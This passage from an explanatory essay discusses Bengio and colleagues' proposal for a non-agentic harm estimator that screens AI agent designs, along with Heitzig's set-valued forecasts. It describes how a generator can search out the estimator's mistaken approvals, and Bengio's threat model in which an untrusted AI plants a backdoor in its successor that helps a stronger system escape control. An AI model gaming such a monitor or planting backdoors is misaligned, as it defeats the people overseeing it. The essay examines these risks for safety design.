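In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all satisfy this equation. The scaffold must therefore choose among them by a rule, such as picking the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which here is 10%. People have to choose that rule, but at least it is written in code they can audit.

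### What the paper proves

Bengio and colleagues prove that the target of training is consequence-invariant. The target is the set of probabilities that follow from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. A real network only approximates them, so the paper also bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous estimator, meaning one whose use raises the risk of a stated harm beyond a set limit, even with safety checks in place:

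P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

When randomly initialised estimators are grouped by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's dangerous share. After training, the dangerous share is therefore at most C times R in every group, and so also overall. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance that a trained estimator is dangerous is at most one in a billion.

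Nearly everything therefore depends on R and C, which the paper concedes nobody can compute directly in practice. It argues that C should be small because nothing in consequence-invariant training favours dangerous estimators, and that R should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In one example, the estimator checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and the chatbot can harm 100 users only if the estimator wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If 1% of estimators would make any given one of these errors and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The figure is only illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors are probably far from independent, since a network that misses one kind of manipulation with the first user is likely to miss it with the other 99.

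The safety case also assumes that nobody has skewed the data to produce a harmful result, and that safety checks based on the ideal probabilities would keep the total risk within the limit. It doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes due to a lack of data, or several estimators interacting.

### One design, one query

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how the estimator could judge a software patch before anyone installs it, by giving the probabilities that it will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness. The estimator can judge an agent specification in the same way.

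Suppose a pension fund wants an agent to manage its payments. People first state a harm H: within two years of release, the agent sends money to an account that the fund hasn't approved. The query then runs as follows, with invented numbers:

1. The generator writes a specification. It also proposes a statement that would bear on the harm, such as "this code treats a live account differently from a test account".
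2. The estimator gives that statement a probability of 4%. It puts the probability of H at 70% if the statement is true and 0.2% if it is false.
3. The probability of H if the fund runs the design is therefore 0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.002, or about 3%.
4. The estimator puts the probability of a comparable theft at 0.1% if the fund keeps its present system.
5. The scaffold compares the two using log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Running the design multiplies the odds of theft by about 31, which adds 3.4 to the log-odds. If the limit is 1, the scaffold withholds the design.

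Another specification with a 0.2% risk would double the odds, add 0.7 and pass.

The fund never has to run a bad design to get these numbers, and it can ask about a period longer than any trial. It can also state the harm in ordinary words, whereas a proof checker would need a formal definition. In an April 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio called such a definition essentially impossible wherever people and society are involved. If a stated harm has several readings, the estimator is supposed to consider all of them, which should make it more cautious. But unstated harms don't count, so an agent that loses the fund's money through terrible investments passes this query. Bengio and colleagues concede that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

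The theorem is less reassuring here than for the chatbot, because it concerns harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, and one mistaken approval is enough to release a dishonest payment agent. If 1% of estimators would make that mistake, the share that would release such an agent is 1%, not 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The fund could ask 50 different questions about each design and reject it if any answer looks bad. This helps to the extent that the estimator's errors on those questions have different causes.

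### Designs that nobody builds

If the scaffold withholds the payment agent, nobody runs it or finds out whether 3% was a good estimate. If the fund releases a design, its results can go into the data for a later estimator, but only designs that looked safe produce results. So over time people will discover some of the estimator's wrong approvals and almost none of its wrong rejections. The lottery among designs avoids this gap because it gives every listed design a chance of a real trial.

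How far to trust the estimate therefore depends on how well the estimator generalises from other data. Bengio and colleagues require that the causal mechanism behind every future event also operated in the past. That is reasonable for physics, and it may be for a payment agent that resembles thousands of existing ones, if the data include their code and records of what they did. It is much more doubtful for agents far more capable than any before them, and people would most want a reliable estimate for those designs. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data will contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers.

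Fornasiere and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which a published prediction affects the outcome, and adding the results to the estimator's training data. But they say that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately "remains an open problem".

The generator can also find the estimator's mistakes by searching, just as an oracle can find mistakes in an AI grader. If the estimator wrongly passes one harmful specification in 1,000, a generator that tries 10,000 harmful specifications will find about ten that pass. Bengio acknowledged in the interview that a goal-seeking system trained separately could find such loopholes. The proposed remedy is to combine the generator and estimator in one network, have it estimate how far to trust its own answers, and keep the search away from designs where the harm estimate is uncertain. That should help with errors the network can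 recognise, but not with those it makes confidently.

### Answering with a set

When several forecasts would each come true, the scaffold still has to choose one. Suppose a founder asks how likely a start-up is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. An oracle that picks one decides the start-up's chances, and the question gives no basis for that choice. Heitzig's proposal to report a range instead removes the choice, and in its general form the answer can be any set of probabilities.

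Let f(C) be the probability of success after the oracle announces the set C. Heitzig would have it report the smallest set for which

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

Here C′ is any part of the set that readers might adopt as their answer. Whichever part they adopt, the resulting probability is still in the set. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists, so the oracle's output is fully determined.

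The rule can give odd answers. In Heitzig's example, the start-up has a 40% chance if the oracle gives no answer. Announcing 40% lowers the chance to about 31%, and repeating the step moves it towards 10%. The reported set runs from 10% to about 26%, with some scattered points above that, and leaves out 80% and 90%. A variant that must include every self-confirming forecast gives a range from 10% to 90%, which treats those forecasts equally but gives the founder very little information. Both rules remove the oracle's discretion, but people still have to choose between the rules.

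Sets may be more useful for judging harm. Heitzig suggests that a safety check could deploy, abstain or defer. For example, if the limit is 1% and a design's estimated harm ranges from 0.2% to 3%, the scaffold could pass the decision to a person instead of relying on a single number in that range. But Heitzig's method doesn't solve the problem of missing outcomes. To find the right set, the oracle must predict the reaction to many possible reports, and only the report it publishes gets a result.

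### Letting AI design its successor

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked Bengio what common practice AI companies should give up. Bengio answered that they shouldn't let an untrusted AI design the next generation of AI, which he called "the most crazy, dangerous bet". A deceptive system could plant a backdoor in code too complicated for people to read in full, and the backdoor could later help a more powerful system escape control.

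The advice is aimed at untrusted systems. Bengio added that if an AI is going to do AI research, people should make very sure it is honest, which leaves room for a system like LawZero's. LawZero expects the Scientist AI to serve as a research tool that proposes hypotheses and as a check on other companies' agents. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio also mentions exploring how such a predictor could help people design safe agents. In the interview, he described a plan to turn the predictor itself into an agent by asking how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. People would still build that agent, rather than asking the Scientist AI to write its own successor. But a scaffold could ask the same question about thousands of agent specifications and keep the best, and it would then in effect be designing agents.

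No one yet has an estimator that could be trusted with this. The 2026 paper lists what the data preparation must achieve but gives no finished method, and the mathematical guarantees apply only to a system trained from scratch. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors and planned to train small models of under 10 billion parameters. It also wants to retrain existing models towards honesty, which is cheaper but loses the guarantees.
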